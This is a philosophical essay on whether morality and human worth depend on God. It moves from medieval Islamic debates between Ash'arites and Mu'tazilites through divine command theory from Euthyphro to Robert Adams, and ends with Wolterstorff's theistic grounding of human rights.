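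Al-Ghazali compares a prophet's listener to a man who is told there is a lion behind him and refuses to turn round until he knows the warning is true. The man doesn't need a duty to turn round, because wanting to stay alive is enough. Al-Ghazali makes the same point about gratitude to God, saying, in the translation Moad uses, that reason is "a guide" rather than a summoner. It shows us the safer path, and our natural self-love makes us take it. Hume later divided the work between reason and feeling in a similar way. Al-Ghazali's answer seems good, because fear can make people examine a prophet's evidence even if they know nothing about right and wrong.

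But they still have to decide whether to believe him. If he parts the sea, they may conclude that whoever controls the sea is on his side, but not yet that his message is true, because a God willing to deceive people could part the sea for a liar. The Ash'arites denied that people can know by reason that deception is evil, and also denied that anything would be evil for God, so they needed another way to rule this out.

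Al-Ghazali argues that God's speech cannot be false because it exists within God, without sounds or letters, and agrees with what God knows. This does not help much, because a human liar's private thoughts may also agree with what he knows. He deceives others through what he says aloud, and people receive from a prophet only words they can hear.

The Ash'arites' comparison with a king is more persuasive. A man announces at court that he is the king's messenger and asks the king to confirm it by doing something unusual, such as standing up and sitting down three times. When the king does so, everyone present knows at once that the man is a messenger, without needing a theory about whether lying is wrong. The king more or less appoints him by standing up, and an appointment cannot be false.

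However, the courtiers then know only that he is the messenger. If his message is that loyal subjects will receive land next year, they must also trust the king to keep his word, which they might do because he has kept it before. But nobody has been able to check God's promises about the next life. The Ash'arites could say that God makes people certain of his truthfulness, just as he makes us certain that he did not turn a mountain to gold overnight, although he could have. Even if he does, they are accepting a certainty without argument, and it is hard to see why a Mu'tazilite may not accept "lying is evil" in the same way.

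'Abd al-Jabbar's own solution also has a gap. According to Moral Apologetics, sane adults immediately know only that lying is evil when it is not meant to do some good. This leaves open the possibility that God deceives people for their own benefit, as doctors used to hide bad news from patients. To rule this out, 'Abd al-Jabbar needs the stronger claim that helpful lies are evil too. He accepted that claim but thought people had to reach it by reasoning. He cannot support it by saying that revelation would otherwise be untrustworthy, because that assumes revelation is trustworthy, which is the point in question.

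His inference from human beings to God is also doubtful. The man who tells the truth for a coin may do so out of habit, or because lying takes more effort, and neither explanation would apply to God.

The Mu'tazilites still seem to have the stronger argument on this point. Someone who relies on a revelation needs a reason to think its author is truthful, and the revelation cannot provide one, since a deceiver would also claim to be truthful. The reason need not be moral, because knowing that God never lies would be enough, whether or not lying is wrong. But the most natural reason to expect the truth from a being whose promises we cannot check is that it is good and that good beings don't deceive people for no reason. A believer who reasons this way uses some moral knowledge before trusting the revelation.

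### Al-Maturidi's middle position

Al-Maturidi (d. 944), a theologian from Samarkand, considered the problem as it appears to someone who meets several religions. Madrasa Discourses' *1.2.2 Māturīdī, Kitāb al-Tawḥīd* gives his argument that if every group relied only on its own traditions, nothing could settle their disagreements, so they must appeal to reason, which they all share.

Al-Maturidi therefore gave reason a larger role than the Ash'arites did, and thought it could recognise some acts as good or evil. But he did not share 'Abd al-Jabbar's view, which Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.3.3, "Al-Maturidi"* summarises as the claim that revelation only gives people the means to ends they already know by reason. The article describes reason in al-Maturidi's thought as a "junior partner" to God's command. His followers later disagreed about how large a role reason has.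 Those in Samarkand held that someone who had never heard of a prophet would still have a duty to believe in God, while many in Bukhara held that nobody has any duties until a prophet comes.

The middle position handles the problem of trust better than the Ash'arite one, since it allows people to judge a supposed prophet by what they already know. But if people must use reason to check whether a revelation is genuine, reason is not really subordinate to revelation at that stage. It is also unclear what someone should do if she accepts a prophet on good evidence and he then commands something that seems evil to her.

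### What al-Ghazali thought morality was

Scholars interpret al-Ghazali in very different ways. George Hourani, in *Reason and Tradition in Islamic Ethics* (1985), called him a theistic subjectivist, for whom "good" and "right" mean only what God wills. Moad argues that defining "obligatory" by God's command is a technical usage for Islamic law. Al-Ghazali also has a general definition, under which an act is obligatory if not doing it leads to harm. Under this definition, a starving man who finds bread must eat it, even if he has never heard of revelation. Whether he would die without it is a matter of fact, just as the right dose of a medicine is a matter of fact even though it differs between patients.

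Moad seems right that what is good can be relative to a person without being a matter of opinion. This is compatible with much of what Shihadeh finds in al-Ghazali, because there can be facts about what benefits someone even if people call acts "good" and "bad" mainly because of their feelings. Anver Emon finds a "soft" natural law in al-Ghazali's legal writings. In Emon's reading, people can reason from the natural order to what is right, but only because God chose to make the world that way and could have made it differently.

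On Moad's reading, the reason to obey God is to avoid harm, mostly in the next life. He compares God's threat of punishment to a gunman's to show that a fact can depend on another's will. But while a gunman gives you a strong reason to hand over your wallet, you do nothing wrong if you refuse. Moad replies that if consequences can give only prudent advice and not moral obligations, natural law theory has the same problem. That may be true, but it does not solve the problem for either view.

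In *The Alchemy of Happiness*, which he wrote in Persian, al-Ghazali also argues for the special position of human beings. A horse can carry loads, as a donkey can, but it can also run fast, so he takes running to be its purpose. Human beings share their appetites with cattle and their anger with beasts of prey. But they also have intellect, with which they can know God and control those impulses, so their purpose lies there. (According to Yaman, al-Maturidi likewise thought that reason is what distinguishes humans from animals.)

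Al-Ghazali assumes that human beings are worth more than animals. He begins by saying that we know a human being to be "nobler and more perfect than animals and predatory beasts", but he does not prove it. It also does not follow that whatever only one kind of creature can do is its purpose. His account could still include newborns, because he compares the heart, by which he means the seat of the intellect, to iron, which is always fit to be made into a mirror unless something corrodes it. If every human being is born with this fitness, a newborn already has it, much as Lee and George think she already has a rational nature.

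### What God owes a sheep

Islamic law allows people to slaughter sheep but forbids them to eat pork, so the example in this debate is a sheep rather than a pig. The permission to slaughter sheep was a serious problem for the Mu'tazilites. A sheep has done nothing to deserve being killed, and the person who eats it benefits, which looks like injustice by 'Abd al-Jabbar's definition. Muslim theologians attributed this objection to people they called the Barahima, or Brahmins, who were said to argue that no true prophet could permit something that reason condemns.

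The Mu'tazilites answered that God must compensate animals in the next life for pain that he causes or permits. The compensation must be so large that anyone who understood it would choose to undergo the pain to receive it. They said the same about children who fall ill. They reasoned that young children and animals cannot have duties, so they cannot deserve punishment, and God would wrong them by letting them suffer for nothing.

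The doctrine gives animal pain more weight than most of the theories from Kant onwards that tried to explain what is special about human beings. But compensation does not always justify harm. A man who broke a stranger's arm and left him a fortune would still have wronged him. The Mu'tazilites could reply that a sheep cannot consent to anything, and that we also let surgeons hurt small children without their consent. A surgeon, however, has no other way to help, whereas God could reward the sheep without the pain. Some Mu'tazilites therefore added that the pain must also do some good in this world, for example by warning people to live better. In that case the sheep suffers partly to improve someone else's character, even if God compensates it generously.

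Al-Ghazali mocked the doctrine because it seemed to require God to resurrect every flea that anyone had ever swatted. This implication is awkward but does not show that the principle is false, and God would owe fleas nothing if they cannot feel.

The Mu'tazilites have more difficulty explaining why people may kill a sheep but not a baby, since God could compensate the baby just as generously. 'Abd al-Jabbar could say that killing her also harms her parents and deprives her of a long life, but God could make up for these losses too. We can be sure that the sheep will be compensated because God has permitted people to slaughter it, and he has given no such permission for the baby. We know this only from revelation, so anyone who does not accept the revelation is left with a principle that forbids killing either.

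## Divine command theory from Plato's Euthyphro to Robert Adams

The Mu'tazilites and the Ash'arites were arguing about a question Plato had raised more than a thousand years earlier. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets the title character, who is prosecuting his own father for letting a hired labourer die. Euthyphro is sure that this is pious, because he thinks the pious is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. Socrates replies that their love then cannot be what makes it pious, and Euthyphro never manages to explain what does.

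Philosophers now put the same question to divine command theory, the view that moral obligations consist in or depend on God's commands. If God forbids torture because it is wrong, then it was wrong before he forbade it, and his command does not explain why. The command might still tell people that torture is wrong, as a doctor's warning tells someone that a mushroom is poisonous. If torture is instead wrong because God forbids it, he apparently had no moral reason to forbid it, and he could have made it right by commanding it. The Mu'tazilites gave the first answer about acts such as lying, and the Ash'arites gave the second.

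### The command to sacrifice Isaac

In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham obeys, and God stops him only when he has raised the knife. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), the American philosopher Robert Adams sets out the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. If God commands Abraham to do something, it is not wrong for him to do it.
2. God has commanded Abraham to kill his son.
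3. It is wrong for Abraham to kill his son.

Someone who thinks that God's commands alone determine right and wrong has to deny that it would be wrong for Abraham to kill his son at God's command. Kant instead denied that Abraham could know the command came from God. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he says that Abraham should have told the voice that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. Kant had earlier compared Abraham to an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death. *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* (Bernard, 2015) quotes the passage, in which Kant asks whether such a man's conviction of a revealed doctrine is really strong enough for "daring to destroy a human being on its basis".

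Kant's advice is good for anyone who hears a voice, but it depends on Abraham being more certain that murder is wrong than that the voice is God's, and in Genesis he has been talking to God for years. Kant would answer that nobody can recognise an infinite being by hearing it, however often it speaks. He also thought that a command to break the moral law shows that the speaker is not God. This assumes, as the Mu'tazilites did, that people can know some of that law without revelation.

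*Fear and Trembling* (1843), which the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard published under a pseudonym, takes the opposite view, and *Modern Perspectives on Faith* compares the two. Kierkegaard's narrator contrasts Abraham with Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail. Agamemnon's people could understand him because he put his duty to them above his duty to her. Abraham has no such reason and cannot explain himself to anyone. In ethical terms he intended to murder Isaac, but the narrator thinks a person's duty to God can suspend the ethical. The narrator comes closest to denying that whatever God commands is morally permissible, since he thinks Abraham's act was ethically indefensible and still admires him for it.

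This may well be an accurate account of what such faith would involve, but it gives nobody else a reason to think Abraham was right, as the narrator says. A father who kills his child because of a delusion could describe his situation in the same way.

### Wrongness and water

Adams developed the version of divine command theory that philosophers now discuss most. *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (Adams 1979) starts from a point about chemistry that he takes from Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. People used the word "water" for the clear liquid they drank and washed in long before chemists discovered that this liquid is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. So water could not have been anything other than H₂O, but nobody could have learned this by thinking about what "water" means.

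Adams thinks that wrongness is similar. Anyone who can use the word "wrong" knows that people generally oppose wrong acts, and can give examples, such as torturing children for fun. This knowledge does not tell them what wrongness is. To find out, Adams looks for the property that best fits the role the word plays. It should meet five conditions:

- Acts have it or lack it whatever anyone thinks.
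- It belongs to most of the important kinds of act that people consider wrong.
- It helps to explain why people came to consider those acts wrong.
- Understanding it gives people more reason to oppose those acts, not less.
- It fits the common feeling that morality has a sanctity greater than that of any human will or institution.

Adams argues that, given what Christians typically believe, the best candidate for wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God, and he concludes that wrongness is this property. In 1973 he had suggested that some believers *mean* this by "wrong", which made it hard to see how they could disagree with atheists about what is wrong. In his later theory, believers and atheists are talking about the same property. An atheist can know that stealing is wrong without knowing that wrongness is being contrary to God's commands, just as someone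 in 1700 could know that the Thames contained water without knowing that water is H2O.

Adams does not conclude that everything would be permissible if there were no God. In that case, wrongness would be whichever other property best fitted the role.

Adams's divine command theory is about the ground of obligation, and he does not offer it as a proof to people who have no religion. He says he will use his own sense of right and wrong to judge which theory is best. A utilitarian could follow the same method and decide that wrongness is failing to produce as much happiness as possible. So Adams's argument rests partly on belief in God and partly on moral intuition, and a doubter may reject either.

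### Why God's commands would not be arbitrary

Adams accepts that acts are right or wrong because of what God commands, but he does not think that everything of value depends on God's commands. In *Finite and Infinite Goods*, he argues that God is the supreme good and that other things are good by resembling him. Kindness is good because God is kind, and no command could change that. God can therefore have reasons for his commands. Torture would be terrible even if God had never forbidden it, and he can forbid it for that reason, but it is *wrong* because he forbids it.

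Most people already distinguish between bad and wrong. It would be very good of Ruth to give a kidney to a stranger, but she does nothing wrong by keeping it. In *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation* (1987), Adams explains the difference by arguing that obligations arise in relationships, in which one person can require something of another. Human relationships explain much about obligation, including why we feel guilty when we let people down. But societies can demand terrible things, so Adams includes God as the most important participant in these relationships.

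It is harder to understand how things resemble God. Perhaps a generous person does, but it is not obvious how a good dinner or a well-played game of chess could. Adams suggests in *Responses* (2002) that this difficulty should not surprise us, since we understand little about God. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less useful for settling whether one creature has more worth than another.

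The American philosopher Mark Murphy thinks that this sort of theory largely escapes the charge of arbitrariness (*Theological Voluntarism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised May 2025). God's reasons may still leave some choices open, such as which day of the week people should rest. But many ordinary obligations also depend on accidents. For example, you have special duties to your neighbours because you happen to live near them.

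Adams's answer creates a problem for the belief that human beings have a special worth. A God who commands people to protect newborns and permits them to kill pigs would give exactly the protection most people want, without any test of ability. Ada and Tom would both have it. But if God has no reason for treating the newborn and the pig differently, her protection is as arbitrary as the choice of a day of rest. If he does have a reason, it might be what she can become, or what kind of being she is, and a doubter can ask the same questions about that reason that he asked before God came into the discussion. Some Christian philosophers say the reason is God's love for human beings.

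### Whether "loving" brings in another standard

Adams includes the word "loving" in his theory because, if wrongness is a certain property, it could not have been a different one. If that property were just being contrary to God's commands, it would be wrong to disobey even a God who commanded cruelty for its own sake, which Adams refuses to accept. In his theory, only a loving God's commands create obligations, so a cruel God could not make cruelty obligatory. Adams also comes close to Kant's view of Abraham, since he finds it hardly credible that a good God would command such a sacrifice.

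Critics object that Adams must already think love is good, or he would have no reason to choose a loving God over a vengeful one. Adams admits that he relies on his own moral convictions here. But how we identify something need not be what makes it that thing. People identify water by its look and taste, for example, but these aren't what make it water. This seems a good answer for obligation.

The objection is stronger when applied to goodness. If God is good because he is loving, love seems to be good independently of God. If instead love is good because God is loving, "God is good" seems to say only that God resembles himself. Stephen Maitzen has argued that divine command theory makes "God is morally good" a tautology. Kremers replies in *Maitzen's Objection from God's Goodness* that Adams's version, read charitably, avoids this problem.

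William Alston, another American philosopher, compared God to the metal bar that once defined the metre. The bar was a metre long because it was the standard, not because it matched some further standard. William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and defender of Christianity, similarly holds that God's nature is the standard of goodness and that God's commands express this nature. On his view, God is necessarily loving and so could not have commanded cruelty.

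The makers of the bar could have chosen another length, though, and it would have served just as well. Hardly anyone thinks that a cruel being would have served just as well as the standard of goodness. Craig can reply that God, unlike the bar, could not have been different. That would mean cruelty could never have been good, but it would not explain why.

A related dispute concerns the sentence "If God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory." Craig and most other defenders of divine command theory say that God could not command it. On a common view in logic, any "if" sentence about something impossible is trivially true, so it is equally true that if God commanded torture, torture would still be wrong. Critics answer that some sentences of this kind are plainly false, such as "If seven were an even number, it would not be divisible by two." They think divine command theory implies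 the sentence about torture non-trivially. Murphy lists contributions from both sides up to 2024. The objection does little to weaken Adams's theory, which already gives the right result for a cruel God. The objection then applies only to a perfectly loving God who commands torture, and such a being is so hard to imagine that our intuitions about it are poor evidence.

### People who hear no command

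Suppose that Ruth has thought carefully about religion and concluded that there is no God. She still ought not to steal, and she knows it. Morriston (2009), in *The moral obligations of reasonable non-believers*, argues that Adams cannot explain her obligation. Adams thinks that a divine command binds people only if God has communicated it and the people it is meant for can understand it as a command. He has a good reason for this, since he thinks it would be unpleasant of God to hold people guilty for failing to guess his unspoken wishes. But Ruth has never received anything she could recognise as a command from God.

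Glenn Peoples answered that divine command theory can account for what unbelievers know about morality. As Peoples reports, Erik Wielenberg thinks this misses the point of Morriston's objection, which is that Ruth would have no obligations if Adams were right, not that she could not know them.

Adams had allowed that God might reveal his commands through the moral feelings of believers and unbelievers. C. Stephen Evans develops this kind of reply in *God and Moral Obligation* (2013). He imagines a hiker lost near the border between Iraq and Iran who sees a sign forbidding her to leave the path. She does not know whether Iraq, Iran or a landowner put it up, but she can reasonably believe that she has to stay on the path. Evans thinks unbelievers can similarly recognise that something is required of them without knowing who requires it.

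Unlike the hiker, who believes that somebody put up the sign, Ruth believes that nobody is behind her sense that stealing is wrong. A landlord who wants a tenant to keep off the roof might, instead of telling her, install a device that makes her uneasy on the stairs. She may stay off the roof and even come to feel that she shouldn't go there, but he has not told her to stay off it. Evans could say that Ruth's conscience is better than the device because it gives her a true belief about what she ought to do. But that belief is true only if God has already given her an obligation, and whether he has done so is the question.

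Wielenberg has raised the harder case of psychopaths. If God's commands reach unbelievers through their moral feelings, the commands may not reach someone who has no such feelings, yet most people think it is wrong for a psychopath to commit murder. Adam Lloyd Johnson replies to Wielenberg in *God and Ethics*.

A divine command theorist can avoid these problems by saying that God's *intention* that Ruth not steal is enough to obligate her. Murphy points out that husbands and wives often feel bound by what the other wants without being told, and that "You didn't tell me to!" is a poor excuse for not helping with the dishes. But spouses usually know that the other person exists, so the comparison does not show that God's intention would bind someone who does not know that God exists.

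### Why obligation should need God at all

Murphy is a theist, but he doubts that Adams has given a good reason to base obligation on God's commands. Adams saves his theory from the charge of arbitrariness by explaining goodness and virtue without commands. Murphy asks why obligation should need commands if goodness and virtue do not.

Adams argues that an obligation requires somebody to make a demand. Murphy answers with what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls a protected reason. When someone with authority tells you to do something, you have a reason to do it and also a reason to disregard some of the reasons against it. But a reason can have this structure even if nobody has made a demand. A newborn's helplessness seems to give Ruth a strong reason to feed the baby and a reason to disregard her own wish to sleep. If so, it is hard to see what we would gain by saying that Ruth has no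 obligation to feed the baby until God commands it.

Evans emphasises accountability instead. If you have an obligation, someone is entitled to hold you to it, and he thinks that for moral obligations that someone is God. Wielenberg argued in 2022 that other people can be entitled to do so too, even by Adams's own criteria. Evans's view does better if a whole society agrees to mistreat someone who can't object, such as a newborn, because then nobody in it will object. But Wielenberg can say that people in that society would still be entitled to object, even if none of them did.

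Murphy also asks what gives God authority over us. If we have a prior duty to obey God, then at least one duty does not come from his commands. *Understanding Divine Authority* (Dodsworth 2011) discusses this as a fundamental problem for divine command theory. Adams replies that he needs no prior duty because wrongness is being contrary to a loving God's commands, just as water is H₂O, and neither identity needs a further fact to explain it. This reply is less persuasive because the comparison with water is not close. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can use water. But if the very idea of an obligation includes a demand, and only God could make demands that bind everyone, then anyone who understands the idea should be able to work out that obligations come from God. Many people who seem to understand it, including many religious philosophers, do not think obligations come from God.

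Murphy has recently proposed thinking of God as a legislator who makes rules instead of a commander who gives orders. This might explain moral rights better, since it is hard to see how an order to Ruth could by itself give Ada a right. He says the proposal is too new for anyone to have tested it properly.

### Craig and Wielenberg on where to stop

Wielenberg (2009), in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism*, argues that morality needs no foundation in God or in anything else because some ethical facts are basic. In his view, these facts hold necessarily, they do not reduce to facts about nature or God, and nothing outside them makes them true. His examples include the facts that pain is bad in itself and that it is wrong to hurt someone just for fun.

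Craig and J. P. Moreland complained that atheists who believe in objective values "just leave them floating in an unintelligible way". According to Peoples, this complaint is not limited to defenders of religion, since Mackie, an atheist, also found objective moral facts too strange to believe in. Craig has also mocked the idea of simply assuming a shopping list of moral truths.

Wielenberg replies that theists have a list too, which includes the claims that there is a being worthy of worship, that we must do what the supreme good commands, and that we have more reason to obey a commander with a better character. As *Wielenberg on moral realism and theism* (2010) explains, Craig thinks that God is a less arbitrary stopping point, partly because God is by definition worthy of worship. But a definition can't show that love and justice make a being worthy of worship. Craig has to take that as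 a basic ethical fact, the kind he said atheists could not have.

Wielenberg seems right that both sides stop at something they do not explain. Craig could still argue that his list of unexplained things is better because it is shorter and one being accounts for everything else on it. Moral Apologetics' *God and Cosmos, Chapter 4, Part II (Moral Value)* describes another objection, from Tristram McPherson, that a theory is worse if it relies on unexplained necessary connections between very different kinds of properties. Wielenberg finds this somewhat plausible but argues that the principle undermines itself. The connection between causing pain and being wrong is of this kind, and the connection between being loving and deserving worship seems to be as well.

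Neither list includes the special worth of human beings. Wielenberg could add it as another basic fact, but Peter Singer could then add that species does not matter. The badness of pain, which is already on Wielenberg's list, applies to pigs too. Craig's list would give human beings special protection only if God's commands do.

### What religious children say about stealing

In *God's Word, Religious Rules* (1993), the psychologists Larry Nucci and Elliot Turiel put something like Socrates' question to children from strict religious communities. They interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules, such as the ban on stealing, and seven other religious rules, such as the ban on working on the holy day. They then repeated the study with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The researchers asked whether religious authorities could change each rule,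 whether it applied to people of other religions, and whether the act would be acceptable if God had said nothing about it.

The children generally thought that stealing would be wrong even if God had made no rule against it, but that acts like working on the holy day were wrong only because of God's word. Kunzman (2003) reports in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education* that over 90% thought acts such as stealing were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. Of the reasons the children gave, 40% of the Mennonites' and 75% of the Jewish children's were about the harm or injustice of the act itself. The Mu'tazilites had separated moral rules from rules of worship in much the same way.

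Nucci concluded that even deeply religious children base their morality on criteria independent of God's word. Kunzman thinks this goes too far. Many of the children's justifications did not mention harm or injustice, and the children who did mention them often cited God's law too. Sam, an 11-year-old Mennonite, kept saying that stealing is wrong because God forbade it, but he also said it would still be wrong if God had not forbidden it. Sam may have learned from his religion that stealing is wrong and later found that his own experience confirmed it.

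Nucci and Turiel also asked 64 Dutch Reformed Calvinist children whether God could make a harmful act right by commanding it. Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, report that children in this research thought stealing would still be immoral. Some of the answers Kunzman quotes are less clear. Cathy, aged ten, said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people but would be all right if God said so. Asked about killing if God were a different kind of God, Faith, aged seventeen, said, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know."

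Reinecke and Solomon asked 129 American children aged four to nine whether God could make it okay to do things like stomp on someone's foot. On average, children of all ages said that he could not. The younger ones also tended to deny that God could change physical facts, such as fire being hotter than snow, so their answers may not have been about morality in particular. Children aged seven to nine were undecided about physical facts but still denied that God could change basic moral rules. Some children may have meant only that God never would do these things, rather than that he could not.

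Religious adults differ in whether they regard their religion's rules as moral rules. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, found that Mormon and Muslim participants classed their religious rules as moral, while Jewish participants did not. Piazza and Landy (2013), in *Lean not on your own understanding*, developed a scale to measure how far people believe that morality is founded on divine authority. They found that this belief accounted for the link between being religious and resisting utilitarian judgements.

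The interviews are good evidence that many believers can judge an act wrong without first consulting a command. This counts against the claim that "wrong" simply means "forbidden by God", which Adams had already given up. It does not refute his later theory, because people could recognise wrongness without knowing what it consists in, just as they can recognise water without knowing any chemistry. The interviews also do not show that the children are right, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out that Nucci sometimes writes as if such findings did.

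Sam's answer is still a problem for Adams, whose theory implies that stealing would not be wrong if a loving God had never forbidden it. Adams could say that stealing would still be bad, because it hurts people, and that an 11-year-old is unlikely to distinguish bad from wrong. He could also say that Sam is mistaken about what would happen without the command, as someone in 1700 might have been mistaken about whether there could be water without hydrogen. Faith's answer fits Adams's theory better. She seems to have thought that God's commands deserve obedience because of what God is like, and so did not know what to say about a God who was different.

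## Wolterstorff and Catholic teaching on God as the source of human worth

A command from God not to kill newborns would not explain why Ruth's daughter Ada matters so much more than a pig. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff tries to explain this in *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) by arguing that every human being has great worth because God loves each of them. The Catholic Church also teaches that human worth comes from God, but adds that people can recognise this worth without revelation.

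### Wolterstorff's argument by elimination

Wolterstorff (2009), in *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?*, gives a short version of the book's argument. It would be very good for him if the Rijksmuseum gave him a Rembrandt for his living room, but the museum doesn't wrong him by keeping it. He thinks you have a right to be treated in a certain way only if any other treatment would fail to respect your worth. A student who has done excellent work has a right to an A for this reason. His argument about human rights then runs:

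1. Every human being has certain rights just by being human.
2. Rights are what respect for worth requires, so every human being has enough worth to explain these rights, and more than any animal has.
3. Worth always depends on something about whoever has it.
4. No ability gives all human beings this worth.
5. Human nature does not give it to them either.
6. God's love would give it to them, if he loves them all equally and permanently.
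7. So if God does love them all in this way, his love explains their rights, and no secular account now available does.

Step 4 relies on species overlap, which Wolterstorff compares to a seesaw. Suppose a philosopher says that human worth comes from the ability to act for reasons. Chimpanzees and porpoises seem to have this ability, so she raises the standard to forming, following and revising a plan of life. The new standard excludes all animals, but it also excludes Ada, her uncle Tom, who has a profound cognitive disability, and anyone with advanced dementia. The philosopher can include them all by requiring only that a being belong to a species whose properly formed members can plan their lives. But belonging to such a species is much less impressive than having the ability itself, and Wolterstorff thinks a chimpanzee that can act for reasons has something better.

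For step 5, he imagines that one neighbour owns a splendid car and another owns one of the same model that will never run. He would tell the second neighbour to scrap it, however good the design. His point is that Tom does have worth, but it must come from something other than the design.

Many theologians say that human worth comes from the image of God, in which Genesis says God created human beings. Wolterstorff argues that if people bear this image because they can reason as God does, or because they rule over other creatures, which also takes reason, then Tom does not bear it. If they bear it because they share a nature that normally includes reason, the image gives Tom no more worth than the car gets from its design. Wolterstorff therefore thinks the image of God is not enough to explain human worth without a further relationship to God that requires no abilities.

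Wolterstorff does not claim to have shown that God exists or loves anyone. He accepts that secular accounts explain the rights of people who can plan their lives, such as Ruth. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will find a secular account that covers Ada and Tom, but he does not rule it out, because the history of philosophy is "filled with strokes of genius".

### Whether he has eliminated everything else

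The Immanent Frame's *Must secular rights fail?* objects that Wolterstorff only asserts that every secular account will fail. This is a little unfair, given his remark about genius, but his list of alternatives has gaps. He says every secular proposal he knows of appeals to an ability, but Eva Kittay appeals to relationships, and Erik Wielenberg thinks some moral facts have no further explanation.

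The comparison with cars also has limits, because some things evidently keep their worth after they are badly damaged. Most people want a car to drive, so a car that can't run has lost what they valued. But Leonardo's *Last Supper* has been flaking since his own lifetime, and few people would swap what is left for a perfect modern copy. Wolterstorff needs a reason to think that human beings are more like cars than like paintings.

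A more basic difficulty is that Peter Singer rejects the second step. He doesn't think Tom has more worth than a pig with similar abilities, so in his view there is no extra worth for God's love to explain. Wolterstorff's argument is religious, but it begins with an intuition about people like Tom and can persuade only those who share that intuition.

### Dworkin and Perry on the sacred

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin based a secular account of human worth on the way people value works of art. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he says that he does not wish there were more paintings by Tintoretto, but would be appalled if someone destroyed one. He calls such things sacred because of how they came to exist. In his view, a human life is the product of natural creation, whether by God or by evolution, and of the effort that parents, others, and eventually the person herself put into it, so killing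 someone wastes both.

This covers both Ada and Tom, but not equally. Dworkin thinks an adolescent's death is worse than a baby's because it wastes more of what people have put into the life. The pig is also a product of evolution and of a farmer's hard work. Dworkin observes that people tend to regard animal species as sacred but not individual animals. Many people do, but that does not show that they are right. He also separates sacredness from rights. Burning a Tintoretto would be terrible, but it would not wrong the painting. So even if he is right, he has not explained why killing Ada wrongs *her*.

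Michael Perry, an American legal scholar, thinks no secular account can work. *Rights as Religious or Secular* (2015) quotes his book *The Idea of Human Rights*, where he calls the idea of human rights "ineliminably religious". He argues that it depends on the belief that every human being is sacred, and that this belief makes sense only if the world has some ultimate meaning. He objects that Dworkin's account shows only that human life inspires awe in us. If that is all "sacred" means, someone who feels no awe at Tom's life has no reason to spare him.

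Dworkin later argued that judgements of value can be objectively true without support from outside morality. In *Religion without God* (2013), he described the belief that life has objective meaning as a religious attitude that atheists can share. If Perry means "religious" this broadly, Dworkin could almost agree with him, but then human rights need neither God nor revelation. If Perry means that they need God, he has to show that every account without God fails, which is as hard for him as for Wolterstorff. The National Humanities Center's *The Sacred and the Humane* (2011) describes a view on which any secular foundation is "really just God by any other name". That view makes the thesis impossible to refute, because a successful secular account would count as a religious one.

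Perry's later claim is more modest. According to *The Morality of Human Rights* (2015), which defends a secular alternative, he argues that nobody has yet found a plausible nonreligious foundation for human rights, and he worries that liberal democracies may lose the intellectual resources to sustain them as religion declines.

### Whether love can give someone worth

Even if God loves every human being, that love might not explain their worth, because some kinds of love respond to worth that is already there, as when someone loves a beautiful piece of music. Wolterstorff needed a kind that creates worth, and at first he chose attachment. His example was a boy called Nathan, who loves an ugly stuffed animal though he knows that other toys are nicer.

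But if you throw away Nathan's toy, you wrong Nathan, not the toy. By the same reasoning, hurting Tom would wrong God, who is attached to him, but not Tom. Weithman (2009), in *God's Velveteen Rabbit*, raised a similar doubt about whether Wolterstorff can explain why violating a right wrongs the person who has it. Redmond (2017) reports in *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights* that Wolterstorff came to agree that attachment cannot explain this.

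Wolterstorff now appeals to God's desire for friendship. If a good and much-loved king wants to be friends with one of his subjects, James, this is an honour for James, and Wolterstorff thinks that honouring people gives them new worth. His evidence is that others can wrong James in a new way. If a neighbour sneers "Big deal!" at the news, James has a right to be angry.

Redmond gives two reasons to doubt this. If James mistakenly believed that the king wanted his friendship, the sneer would wrong him just as much, even though he would have gained no worth. And if James had won a car, sneering at that would wrong him too, but nobody thinks winning a car increases a person's worth. In both cases the neighbour shows contempt for something good in the life of a person who already mattered. God's friendship could still give people worth, but these objections remove Wolterstorff's main reason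 for thinking so.

The Dutch theologian Muis (2014), in *Human rights and divine justice*, agrees with Wolterstorff that human rights ultimately depend on God's relationship with people, but asks why God's love for a person should give that person worth for anyone except the two of them. When one human being loves another, strangers do not have to value the loved one more. Wolterstorff might say that God, unlike an ordinary lover, is a perfect judge of what has worth. God's love would then be excellent evidence of a person's worth, but this would suggest that the person already had it.

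Wessling (2014), in *A dilemma for Wolterstorff’s theistic grounding of human dignity and rights*, applies a version of the Euthyphro dilemma to this view. If God *must* love every human being in this way, then whatever about human beings guarantees his love could explain their worth by itself. If God need not love them all, he could have left out newborns, who would then have had no rights. Wolterstorff could reply that God must love people because of his own nature, not theirs. This avoids the first half of the dilemma, but a God whose nature is to love what he has made would presumably also love other animals, such as pigs.

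Muis would base rights on God's justice instead of his love. If God forbids everyone to murder you, Muis argues, you have a right not to be murdered. An advantage of this view is that justice is more closely connected with rights than love is. But God could also forbid people to cut down a certain tree, and that would not give the tree a right. Muis still has to explain why the commandment against murder protects Ada for her own sake.

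### Why God would choose people and not pigs

In *Does God Ground Human Rights?*, Wollen describes Wolterstorff's answer to the question about animals. God is rational, so he would want friendship only with beings that could return it, and crocodiles by their nature cannot. Tom cannot return it now, but God could enable him to do so in an afterlife.

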